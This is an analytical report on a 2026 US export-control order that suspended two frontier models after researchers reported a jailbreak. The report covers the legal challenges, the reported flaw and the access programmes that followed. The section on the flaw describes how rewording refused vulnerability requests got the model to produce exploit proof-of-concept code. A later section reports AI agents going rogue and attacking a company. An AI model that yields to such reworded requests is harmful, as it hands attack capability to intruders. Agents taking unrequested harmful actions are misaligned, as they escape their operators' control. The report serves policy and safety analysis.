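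Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a chip exporter must also find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and that BIS will presume the exporter knew about the forbidden use if the data centre won't provide enough information. A data centre that begins to provide restricted computing after its chips arrive may need a new authorisation for them, according to National Law Review (2026). Data centres that were already providing it before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence.

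The licence requirement still applies to the chip, though. BIS did not say in the rule that a person who asks a hosted model a question receives an export. The engineer in San Jose is unaffected, since her employer has no embargoed parent company. A chip that an American company buys and runs inside the United States also seems to fall outside the rule, because nobody has exported it.

The rule affects hosted models indirectly. BIS says in the rule's preamble that providing computing power "for" a Chinese company can include providing it to another customer that trains models for that company or supplies models to it. An AI developer that served Chinese clients from a large foreign data centre could therefore create a licensing problem for whoever supplied the chips. But the developer would not need a licence for the model, and its customers in other countries would not be affected.

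The control list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights, and BIS has not replaced it with one for hosted access. BIS could still send another letter. Mayer Brown suggests that it could instead use the 0Y521 series, a holding category on the control list, to publish a technical threshold that would apply to all developers.

### The bill on remote access

Congress has considered giving BIS the power that Lutnick assumed he had. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), which notes that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports at the time. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said in his office's *Lawler’s Remote Access Security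 Act Passes House* (2026) that export controls on physical goods "do not apply to remote access of items".

Critics of the June order ask why the House would vote for a power that BIS already had. The point is fair but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that is in doubt.

The House version of the bill covers access by a foreign person over a network connection, but Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that BIS could use the power only where the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Senate version is narrower. Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* describes it as covering cloud infrastructure, meaning rented computing power, when people or organisations from countries such as China use it from outside the United States. That description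 would not cover a French consultant in Chicago who asks a chatbot for help, because the consultant is not renting computing power, is not from one of those countries and is inside the United States.

An earlier version passed the House in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The current House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. On 17 June a coalition including the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) urged Congress to include it in the annual defence act. Lawler offered the bill's text as an amendment to that act in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The bill was still pending at the end of June, and it is unclear whether Lawler's amendment succeeded.

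### Challenges to the order

Anthropic negotiated over the June order rather than suing, but one of its customers, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians who work from Canada, and it said that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, as quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions statute, and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act.

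The last claim faced a serious obstacle. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions, but ECRA exempts most export-control decisions from both provisions. A challenger therefore has to argue that the order violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded what the statute allows, which is harder to prove than the usual complaint that an agency acted hastily and gave poor reasons.

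Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order had needed no interagency review because BIS can issue an is-informed letter without formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, although they review licence applications. That may be enough for section 744.22(b), but it doesn't explain how Lutnick could also use the provision on emerging technology without the interagency process that goes with it. Kessler denied that a call from Amazon was the basis for the order and said that it reflected "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as quoted in S&P Global. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was CAISI's job. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained more broadly that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

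#### Free speech

Courts have treated export controls on code as a free-speech problem before. In the 1990s the government required licences for publishing encryption software online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged this requirement, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on his speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court could decide. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

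The government argued in these cases that it was regulating what encryption code does when run, regardless of any ideas the code expresses. It could make much the same argument about a model that writes exploits. The precedents also concern people who wanted to publish their own code, whereas Anthropic keeps its code secret and sells its model's answers. The encryption cases don't settle the newer question of how far the First Amendment protects those answers.

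Legion also relied on the Berman Amendment, which stops the government from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials". The amendment is a strong protection in sanctions cases, but Lutnick had used ECRA, which has no such clause. The Treasury already uses sanctions to bar some cloud services to Russia, but according to the Harvard essay, sanctions would be an even shakier basis for the June order, partly because of the amendment.

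A case about gun designs suggests that challengers may do better with procedural arguments than with free-speech arguments. The State Department had long maintained that export law let it restrict the online publication of files for 3D-printing guns, then tried to allow it. Several states sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (2019), struck down the change because the department had not followed the procedure the statute required. The case involved a different statute and a loosening of controls, but it shows that judges do not always defer to the government on exports.

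#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment requires a fair procedure, usually notice, reasons and a chance to respond, before the government takes away someone's property or liberty. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, complained that an agency had shut off commercial AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

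Kessler replied on the evidence that the government makes its own assessments of the risks of frontier models. The government could defend the lack of warning by pointing out that in an emergency it may sometimes act first and hold a hearing later, and that courts give it a lot of freedom over foreign trade. How persuasive this is depends partly on how urgent the danger was. Legion would also have had to explain why it could challenge the loss of access for its American staff, since Lutnick's order did not bar them. They lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users.

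A company that could prove retaliation would have a stronger case. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over how the military could use its models. In August, US District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The outlet expected the government to fight the decision.

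Her ruling concerned a different measure under different law. Rozenshtein called that designation legally dubious but thought the export order was at least plausible on its face. He also noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. These facts are grounds for suspicion, but they do not show that Lutnick was punishing Anthropic.

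No court ruled on any of these arguments, because Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access. The government kept its legal theory when it lifted the controls. In the letter of 26 June, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick still described giving the approved organisations access to Mythos 5 as exporting it to them. On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports of the two models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", as quoted in Fox Business. BIS had not withdrawn the three opinions in which it took the opposite view of software that people use over the internet.

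## Did the reported flaw justify the order?

On the public evidence, the flaw Amazon reported was a weak reason to take Fable 5 off the market and an even weaker reason to withdraw Mythos 5. The government had a better argument based on the models' general capabilities, but that argument would have been just as strong before Amazon's tests.

This judgement could change if more information came out. The government has not published an analysis of the flaw, and Amazon does not discuss what it tells governments. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic or from people Anthropic consulted.

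### What Amazon's researchers obtained

The fullest outside description of the reported flaw comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

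According to Moussouris, the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus (Anthropic's older, weaker line of models) on open-source code with publicly recorded vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, but it did much the same work when the researchers described the task differently. After several further steps by hand, the researchers had scripts for testing whether the repairs worked.

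The researchers tested Fable 5 on code with published vulnerabilities and code with planted ones, so the tests don't show it finding an unknown flaw in software that people use. A model may have read about the published vulnerabilities during training. The planted ones are a better test of skill because the model can't have memorised them, but the researchers decided how hard they would be to find. Anthropic said on 12 June that the demonstration it had reviewed involved a small number of minor vulnerabilities, all already known and apparently simple.

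The most worrying result was a piece of code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic left this out of its statement on 12 June and mentioned it only on 30 June. According to Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the code seems to be what alarmed the White House. Stamos calls such code a "proof of concept". Moussouris's "scripts that test the patches" may well be the same thing, because a common way to check a patch is to attack the patched program and see whether the attack still works. An intruder could start from the same script, but would still need to find a victim who had not installed the patch, adapt the code to that victim's system and usually combine it with other flaws to achieve anything useful.

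### How far past the safeguards?

Anthropic's defence relies on its "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. For example, they might block a student's request for help with a faulty homework program because the request looks a little like a search for vulnerabilities.

If a student rewords a blocked request and gets a harmless answer, he has bypassed a safeguard without learning anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. It usually rates a narrow harmful jailbreak as low to moderate in severity, because an attacker needs another jailbreak for the next task. A universal jailbreak lets him go from finding a flaw to exploiting it and breaking into a network without looking for another way past the filters.

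Anthropic classifies every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, as minor. It says Amazon's technique gave access to routine defensive work and exposed no ability specific to Mythos.

That label is somewhat generous. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it listed exploit writing among the high-risk tasks that the model should refuse, and Amazon's researchers got at least one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic's post of 30 June also gives searching for vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, one that could come from a defender or an attacker, which would place it beyond the margin. The company does allow that minor jailbreaks sometimes extend to ambiguous requests. It could also reply that an exploit for a simple, published flaw is much less dangerous than one for an unknown flaw. That reply is reasonable, but the grade would then depend on what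 an attacker could already do without Fable 5.

### What weaker models could do

Anthropic reports that, in its tests, many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It says that every model it tested on the exploit demonstration also produced the same result as Fable 5. It tested those three models, four other Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and GPT-5.4.

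Haiku 4.5 is the smallest of these Claude models. If it could write the demonstration, the demonstration provides almost no information about the abilities that made Mythos worth restricting. Techzine describes Kimi K2.7 as open source, and an American order cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

However, Anthropic was testing its own defence, and it did not say how many attempts each model needed or how much help it got. Finding a flaw in a short file chosen because it contains one is far easier than finding one in a million lines of code. If Anthropic gave the weaker models the same files that Amazon gave Fable 5, the comparison is fair for judging Amazon's report. It does not show that the models are equally dangerous in general, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they are.

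Several experts agree with Anthropic, though few of them had seen much of the evidence. Moussouris read the report but does not describe running any tests. Stamos said he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models don't also present (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). Techzine's commentator also considers the jailbreak minor "at most" but admits knowing very little about the specifics. No independent laboratory appears to have published a replication.

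Still, Anthropic named the models, so anyone in the government with a copy of the report could have checked the claim in an afternoon. No official has publicly said the results are wrong.

### The case for the order

Anthropic had spent two months warning that this family of models was dangerous. David Sacks, the former AI czar, said on a podcast quoted by O'Brien that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". This is Sacks's paraphrase, but officials who had heard such warnings would understandably react strongly to news of a bypass.

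Sacks set out the government's reasoning in the X post in which he accused Amodei of refusing a fix. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the post. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He argued that it is hard to call a bypass anything but serious when it lets people operate a cyberweapon, and he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

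The case for the order is stronger than Anthropic's supporters tend to admit. Fable 5's safety depends on its safeguards, and Amazon's researchers got past one of them within about two days of the release. Even an official who doesn't think Amazon's results were dangerous may worry about what a more determined person would get with another week of trying. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic's launch post supports the claim that the company knew a jailbreak was possible.

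The government could also argue that wrongly leaving Fable 5 available would have been harder to reverse than wrongly suspending it. If the model had helped someone shut down a hospital's computers, no later order could have undone the harm. A suspension can be lifted, and Fable 5 came back after 19 days. When the facts are unclear and one mistake is much easier to reverse than the other, it makes sense to act first and investigate afterwards.

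Officials may also have had a recent test of Mythos in mind. On 11 June, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that the head of the NSA had described Mythos breaking into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to The Next Web (2026). The remark concerned an authorised test in which Mythos worked alongside other tools, as Tom's Hardware reported after the journalist who first published the quotation issued a correction, but it spread online as a story about Anthropic's model hacking the NSA. The test did not show what a stranger could do with Fable 5, but an official who had heard about it would have had good reason to fear even a partial leak of Mythos's abilities.

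Anthropic also accepts that a government should be able to stop a release. In an essay published days before the order and quoted by Rozenshtein, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment showed its risks were unacceptable. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated the point in its statement of 12 June, so its quarrel with the government was about evidence and procedure.

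The weak step in the government's case is the claim that the bypass unlocks Mythos, the more advanced model. Fox Business reported that the bypass "opened the full cyber abilities" of Mythos, and Sacks's talk of operating a cyberweapon implies much the same. Nobody has offered public evidence for this, and both Moussouris's description of the report and Stamos's account of Amazon's claims contradict it.

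Without that step, the government has only the argument from precaution, which supports a short pause. Officials could have asked for a few days to reproduce the finding and see whether the technique went further, and their telephone request on Friday afternoon might have led to a pause like that. The order that followed had no end date and set no condition that Anthropic could meet to have it lifted.

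### The case against the order

On Sunday 14 June, Stamos and other security professionals published an open letter, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" according to SC Media, asking Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Cairncross to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatories that evening and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and a security researcher at Nvidia. The signatures are evidence of how the profession felt about the order but not separate evidence about the flaw, since Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had signed without reading Amazon's report.

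The letter's main complaint is that the order took the best tools away from defenders while attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Moussouris goes further and denies that Amazon found a bypass. In her view, defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and a model that can't help with this is of little use to them.

She is right about the value of the work, but Fable 5 refused to do it until the researchers asked in a different way, so something Anthropic meant to block got through. Whether Anthropic should have been blocking it is a separate question.

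Stamos distinguishes helping with a given piece of code from conducting an attack. He told Axios that nobody can give Fable 5 all of Linux, a widely used operating system, and ask it for every security bug, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. He said only the Mythos versions could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. These limits apply to Fable 5 only while its safeguards hold, so it matters a great deal that Amazon's bypass was narrow.

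Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also objected that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks in current models, according to the Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times. Anthropic agrees, and said that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall, that standard would essentially halt all new frontier model releases.

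The objection is right that a government cannot use a test every model fails to tell a dangerous release from a safe one, but this doesn't show that every release is safe. Someone who thought Mythos's abilities dangerous enough could accept everything Toner says about jailbreaks and still conclude that Anthropic should never have sold Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic itself took nearly that position until June. The disagreement is therefore about how much harm a partial bypass allows, and the public evidence on this favours Anthropic.

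Toner also objects that export controls were the wrong tool because they kept allied governments from using the models for their own defence. Including Mythos 5 in the order made this problem worse. Amazon had shown a weakness in the safeguards on Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic relied on vetting its users, so a way round Fable 5's filters was no reason to cut off a power company that Anthropic had already approved. Officials also worried about suspected Chinese access to Mythos, but that would have called for checking the list of users.

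The harm to defenders is hard to measure. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, said in Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) that the controls restricted only the organisations that most needed to test their systems. That is an exaggeration, because any criminal who had been using Fable 5 lost it too. Defenders also kept Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the other models that could reproduce Amazon's results. If those models were good enough to make the flaw unimportant, they were also decent substitutes for similar work during the shutdown. The complaint is stronger for Mythos 5, because Glasswing members had no equal replacement for it.

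### The new classifier and the view from CAISI

Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing a flaw of this type would take weeks of research, and that another could still appear. Anthropic needed about two and a half weeks. On 12 June, it could not have trained and tested a new classifier to fix the bypass in 90 minutes, so it had little choice but to withdraw the model.

Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may still give some information, though too little to help an attacker. No outside body has published a test of the 99% figure, which covers only the technique Amazon described. A determined attacker would also try variations. Even without variations, a 1% failure rate would give someone who made 100 independent attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.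 That many attempts would appear in Anthropic's records, which is why the company combines its classifiers with monitoring.

When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is among the models that can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. Opus 4.8 may refuse some of these requests too, but if Anthropic's tests are right, the classifier blocks very little that an attacker couldn't get from Opus 4.8.

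Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive when it was first released, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Moussouris had predicted in June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was too pessimistic about whether the technique could be blocked, but apparently right that blocking it would make the model less useful.

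The closest thing to an official technical judgement comes from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly made the order necessary.

But the quotation is Anthropic's, and CAISI's view seems to be public only through it. "Extraordinarily strong" is not a measurement, and the safeguards could be the best in the industry and still not good enough for this model. It is also unclear whether CAISI had reached its view of the old safeguards by 12 June. If it had, Lutnick overrode or ignored his own specialists. Acting before they had finished testing would be easier to defend in an emergency.

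In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Lutnick said he was lifting the controls after Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The government thus got a broader promise of cooperation in addition to the classifier. Anthropic says it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so it might have given much of this without an order.

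### Were rivals left alone?

The June order did not cover OpenAI's models, even though GPT-5.5 could reproduce Amazon's results. GPT-5.5 had also completed the same British test of a simulated network attack as Mythos Preview, but less often. An administration official told Axios that other models did not meet the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration.

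How convincing this is depends on what the government feared. If the danger was what Amazon's researchers had obtained, GPT-5.5 posed it too, and officials had no good reason to single out Fable 5. If they feared the abilities that the safeguards restricted, starting with the strongest model made some sense. But then the strength of each company's safeguards should also have mattered, because a weaker model with poor safeguards might be easier to misuse. The research non-profit FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that its attacks found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. FAR.AI published those results in late July, after Anthropic had added its new classifier, and the tests would not have registered a bypass as narrow as Amazon's.

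The charge of unequal treatment is therefore fair for 12 June, but less so for the following weeks. On 26 June OpenAI said it was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, according to O'Brien. The government appears to have applied its concern to the next strong model. However, it only made a request of OpenAI, whereas in the earlier case it threatened criminal penalties, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout.

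### Incidents later in the summer

In July, OpenAI's agents went rogue and targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) lists the incident among several recent security breaches involving advanced models. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies called for urgent work on defences against AI-enabled hacking.

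The July incident supports the general fear that frontier models could soon do serious damage to real companies, which Amazon's chief executive had also expressed to officials. But it hadn't happened yet when the government acted in June, so the Commerce Department could not have relied on it. The incident also involved a different kind of failure. Amazon's researchers had persuaded a model to answer a question it was supposed to refuse, whereas OpenAI's agents took harmful actions that nobody had asked for. A better filter on customers' requests or a rule about their nationality would do little to prevent that.

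Later evidence would count for more if it were directly about Fable 5's safeguards. If someone used Amazon's technique to attack a real company, that would suggest Anthropic had underrated the flaw. A universal jailbreak found soon after release would support the officials who thought the first bypass was a warning. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, but the model had been available to the public for only three days before the shutdown.

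## Who kept or regained access, and who chose them?

No customer is reported to have kept access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 after the night of 12 June. When Mythos 5 came back two weeks later, only organisations approved by the Commerce Department could use it. Until June, the companies that built restricted models had chosen who could use them, though officials had already tried to influence the choice.

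### How developers choose

When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June, it looked for those whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. Anthropic estimated that for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This standard favours companies and non-profits whose code is widely used. A regional hospital would probably not meet it, however often criminals attack hospitals. New members also had to meet security requirements, which Anthropic's announcement did not specify. Members could use the model to search their code for flaws, write patches, check new software before release and test their networks' defences by staging attacks.

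In the spring, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the original 50, but Trump administration officials objected on security grounds, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. One of the newspaper's sources said officials were also concerned that more users would take up computing power and hamper the government's own use of Mythos. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that some agencies were trying to get the model at the time, even though the administration was also trying to blacklist Anthropic. The government was therefore competing with other customers as well as advising on security. The June expansion was about twice the size of the one officials had opposed, so they had either changed their minds or lacked a veto.

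OpenAI started with a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* offered a specialised model to people defending critical infrastructure. In May the company launched a broader security programme, Daybreak, which at first had three levels of access, according to CyberScoop. It reorganised the programme in August. Approved users of Daybreak Blue get general-purpose models with fewer safeguards, and approved users of Daybreak Red also get models trained for security work.

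OpenAI's own figures show how much the choice of level matters. At launch, Blue removed the classifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the models answered requests for advanced work such as combining several exploits. Sol answered 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Red, answered 95.0%. OpenAI picked the requests for their difficulty, so Blue makes a bigger difference to more ordinary work, but it barely helps with writing exploits.

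OpenAI decides whom to admit by considering an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security for others. The last factor depends heavily on OpenAI's judgement. Buying other OpenAI products does not guarantee access. Members may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they cannot resell their access or build it into a product for their own customers.

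### The list of 26 June

Lutnick approved more than 100 organisations in the annex to his letter of 26 June. Anthropic described them as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". A source told Reuters, in a story carried by Hiru News, that the list included many Fortune 500 companies and many existing members of Glasswing.

The announcement did not name the companies, and *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the next day that it was unclear which ones would benefit. Lutnick wrote that he had evaluated the risk of diversion and found the safeguards good enough for "certain trusted partners", but in the passages that reporters quoted he did not explain what made a partner trusted.

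Many Glasswing members must have been left out. Anthropic counted about 200 organisations in the programme after the June expansion, although the new ones still had to meet its security requirements. Reuters' source put the total at about 100, perhaps for that reason. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that every approved organisation was American, so members abroad were still waiting. Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that some American members were waiting too.

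The letter also made a person's employer matter more than their nationality. A French engineer at an approved company could use Mythos 5 again, while an American at an unlisted company could not, although export law had never required a licence to serve her. The list of employers left little need to collect users' citizenship. Mondaq notes that Anthropic had meanwhile changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect this information, presumably to comply with the original order.

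### GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day Lutnick sent the letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group instead of the public. It had shown the government the model beforehand. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government asked for the limited release and that the company had "shared" with officials who the participants were.

Press accounts give officials a larger role. O'Brien reported that only customers approved by the administration could use Sol, and that there were about 20 so far, none named by OpenAI. Bloomberg reported that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026). The difference may be small in practice, because officials can object to a name if a company restricts a product at the government's request and then shows them its customer list. But OpenAI had received no order and could legally have ignored an objection.

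OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from developers, businesses, security teams and partners abroad. It agreed to a short preview because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks, and meanwhile worked with the administration on a repeatable procedure. OpenAI had judged Sol below "Critical", the top risk level in its safety policy, after the model found bugs in two web browsers but failed to turn them into a complete working attack. But it acknowledged that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

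The preview also covered two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as about as capable as GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, so holding Terra back did little for security. It is unclear whether officials had asked for that or OpenAI found it easier to release the series together. The restriction on Sol proved temporary, and by late November customers could use it with its standard safeguards without special approval.

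### CNBC's report and the White House's denial

On 17 July, CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that officials had begun dictating which companies could use new frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One of them said that future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval for each partner. CNBC also reported that Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration had launched that week, would put the White House in charge of who got new models.

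A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies choose whether to take part in testing. The official said companies alone decide when to release a model and how widely.

The denial is wrong about June, when Lutnick decided by name who could receive Mythos 5 without a licence. It is more defensible for the period after 30 June, because no public rule required Anthropic or OpenAI to clear their partners with anyone. But the Commerce Department could still withdraw access, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted, and Anthropic had just lost its two best products for more than two weeks. A company in that position will ask before it adds a partner, whether or not it has to. The White House official could have been describing the arrangement's legal status, and CNBC's sources how the same arrangement worked in practice.

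Later events only partly match what CNBC's sources said. In October Anthropic announced that it would vet members of its least restricted programme together with the government. Under the published rules for its other programmes and for OpenAI's Daybreak, applicants apply to the developer, and the rules do not mention government approval. CNBC also reported that the future of Glasswing and Daybreak was in doubt. Anthropic has since made Glasswing part of something larger, and OpenAI has expanded Daybreak.

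In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated 3 August, seven weeks after the June order, five Democratic senators asked the administration which officials make these decisions and under what legal authority. They also asked how a company can present evidence or appeal, how the government tells an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and how it would treat developers with comparable models consistently. They gave the administration 30 days to reply.

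### Access at the end of 2026

Anthropic and the administration kept working on the Glasswing expansion after the controls ended. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* set out plans to widen the company's Cyber Verification Program, which until then had let approved organisations use its weaker Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions. On 6 October Anthropic merged the programme with Glasswing. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes the three resulting tiers, and Anthropic gives further rules on who may apply. The table compares these tiers with Daybreak's as of 30 November.

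| Tier | Who can get it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Responding to attacks, analysing malware |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only | Also attacking systems with the owner's permission, to test them |
| Anthropic, Specialized | A small group of organisations, vetted jointly with the US government; includes former Glasswing members | Testing power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
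| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, businesses and governments | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with rare exceptions for individuals | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red members with a separate approval | OpenAI's most capable security model |

Members of every Anthropic tier can use the newest Mythos models, but the company varies the safeguards by tier. An independent researcher in the Defense tier can use the same family of models as a power company in the Specialized tier, but will get more refusals.

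Blue's benefits also depend on the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and on GPT-6 Sol and Luna. On GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September, Blue members still face the standard safeguards unless their organisation also has approval for Red. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they must have Red approval and switch Red on for the request. An individual who joined Blue in the summer to get fewer refusals on OpenAI's best model had lost that benefit by the autumn, because OpenAI had released a better model on which Blue alone did not reduce refusals.

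OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November under even tighter conditions. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. This was a reaction to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that OpenAI also trained the model to be more cautious about users' intentions. OpenAI must verify an organisation's security setup before the organisation can use the model, and requests sent through OpenAI's programming interface must come from approved internet addresses.

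### What testers get

Government bodies can test both what a model can do and how good its classifiers are. Testers have to switch the classifiers off for the first kind of test, because the results would otherwise mostly measure refusals, and leave them on and attack them for the second. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards disabled, and CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them.

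On 30 June Anthropic promised "designated government partners" earlier access to models and safeguards whenever a new model materially advances capabilities that matter for national security. It also promised to provide the government's testers with computing power and assign staff to work beside them. That should speed up testing, though it makes the testers more dependent on the company whose models they are testing. The Commerce Department had reached testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

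Private evaluators mostly attack the safeguards. OpenAI had outside experts do this to GPT-5.6 Sol before and during its preview, and FAR.AI also attacked safeguards in its July tests. Anyone with an account can try something similar on a public model, but no outsider could try it on Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July. Independent researchers could not check whether Amazon's technique was as minor as Anthropic claimed, and by the time the model returned, Anthropic had added a classifier to block the technique. The order therefore made it harder to gather evidence that might have shown whether the order was justified.

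A researcher who wants to use a model without classifiers has to apply to one of the programmes for defenders. Since August, approved individuals have been able to use GPT-5.6 Sol without them through Daybreak Blue. Since September, OpenAI has required these users to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that proves their identity. Astra is not available on those terms. The programmes also suit some research poorly, because OpenAI limits Daybreak to authorised defensive work. An academic who wants to measure how much a model would help a criminal has to argue that her study qualifies.

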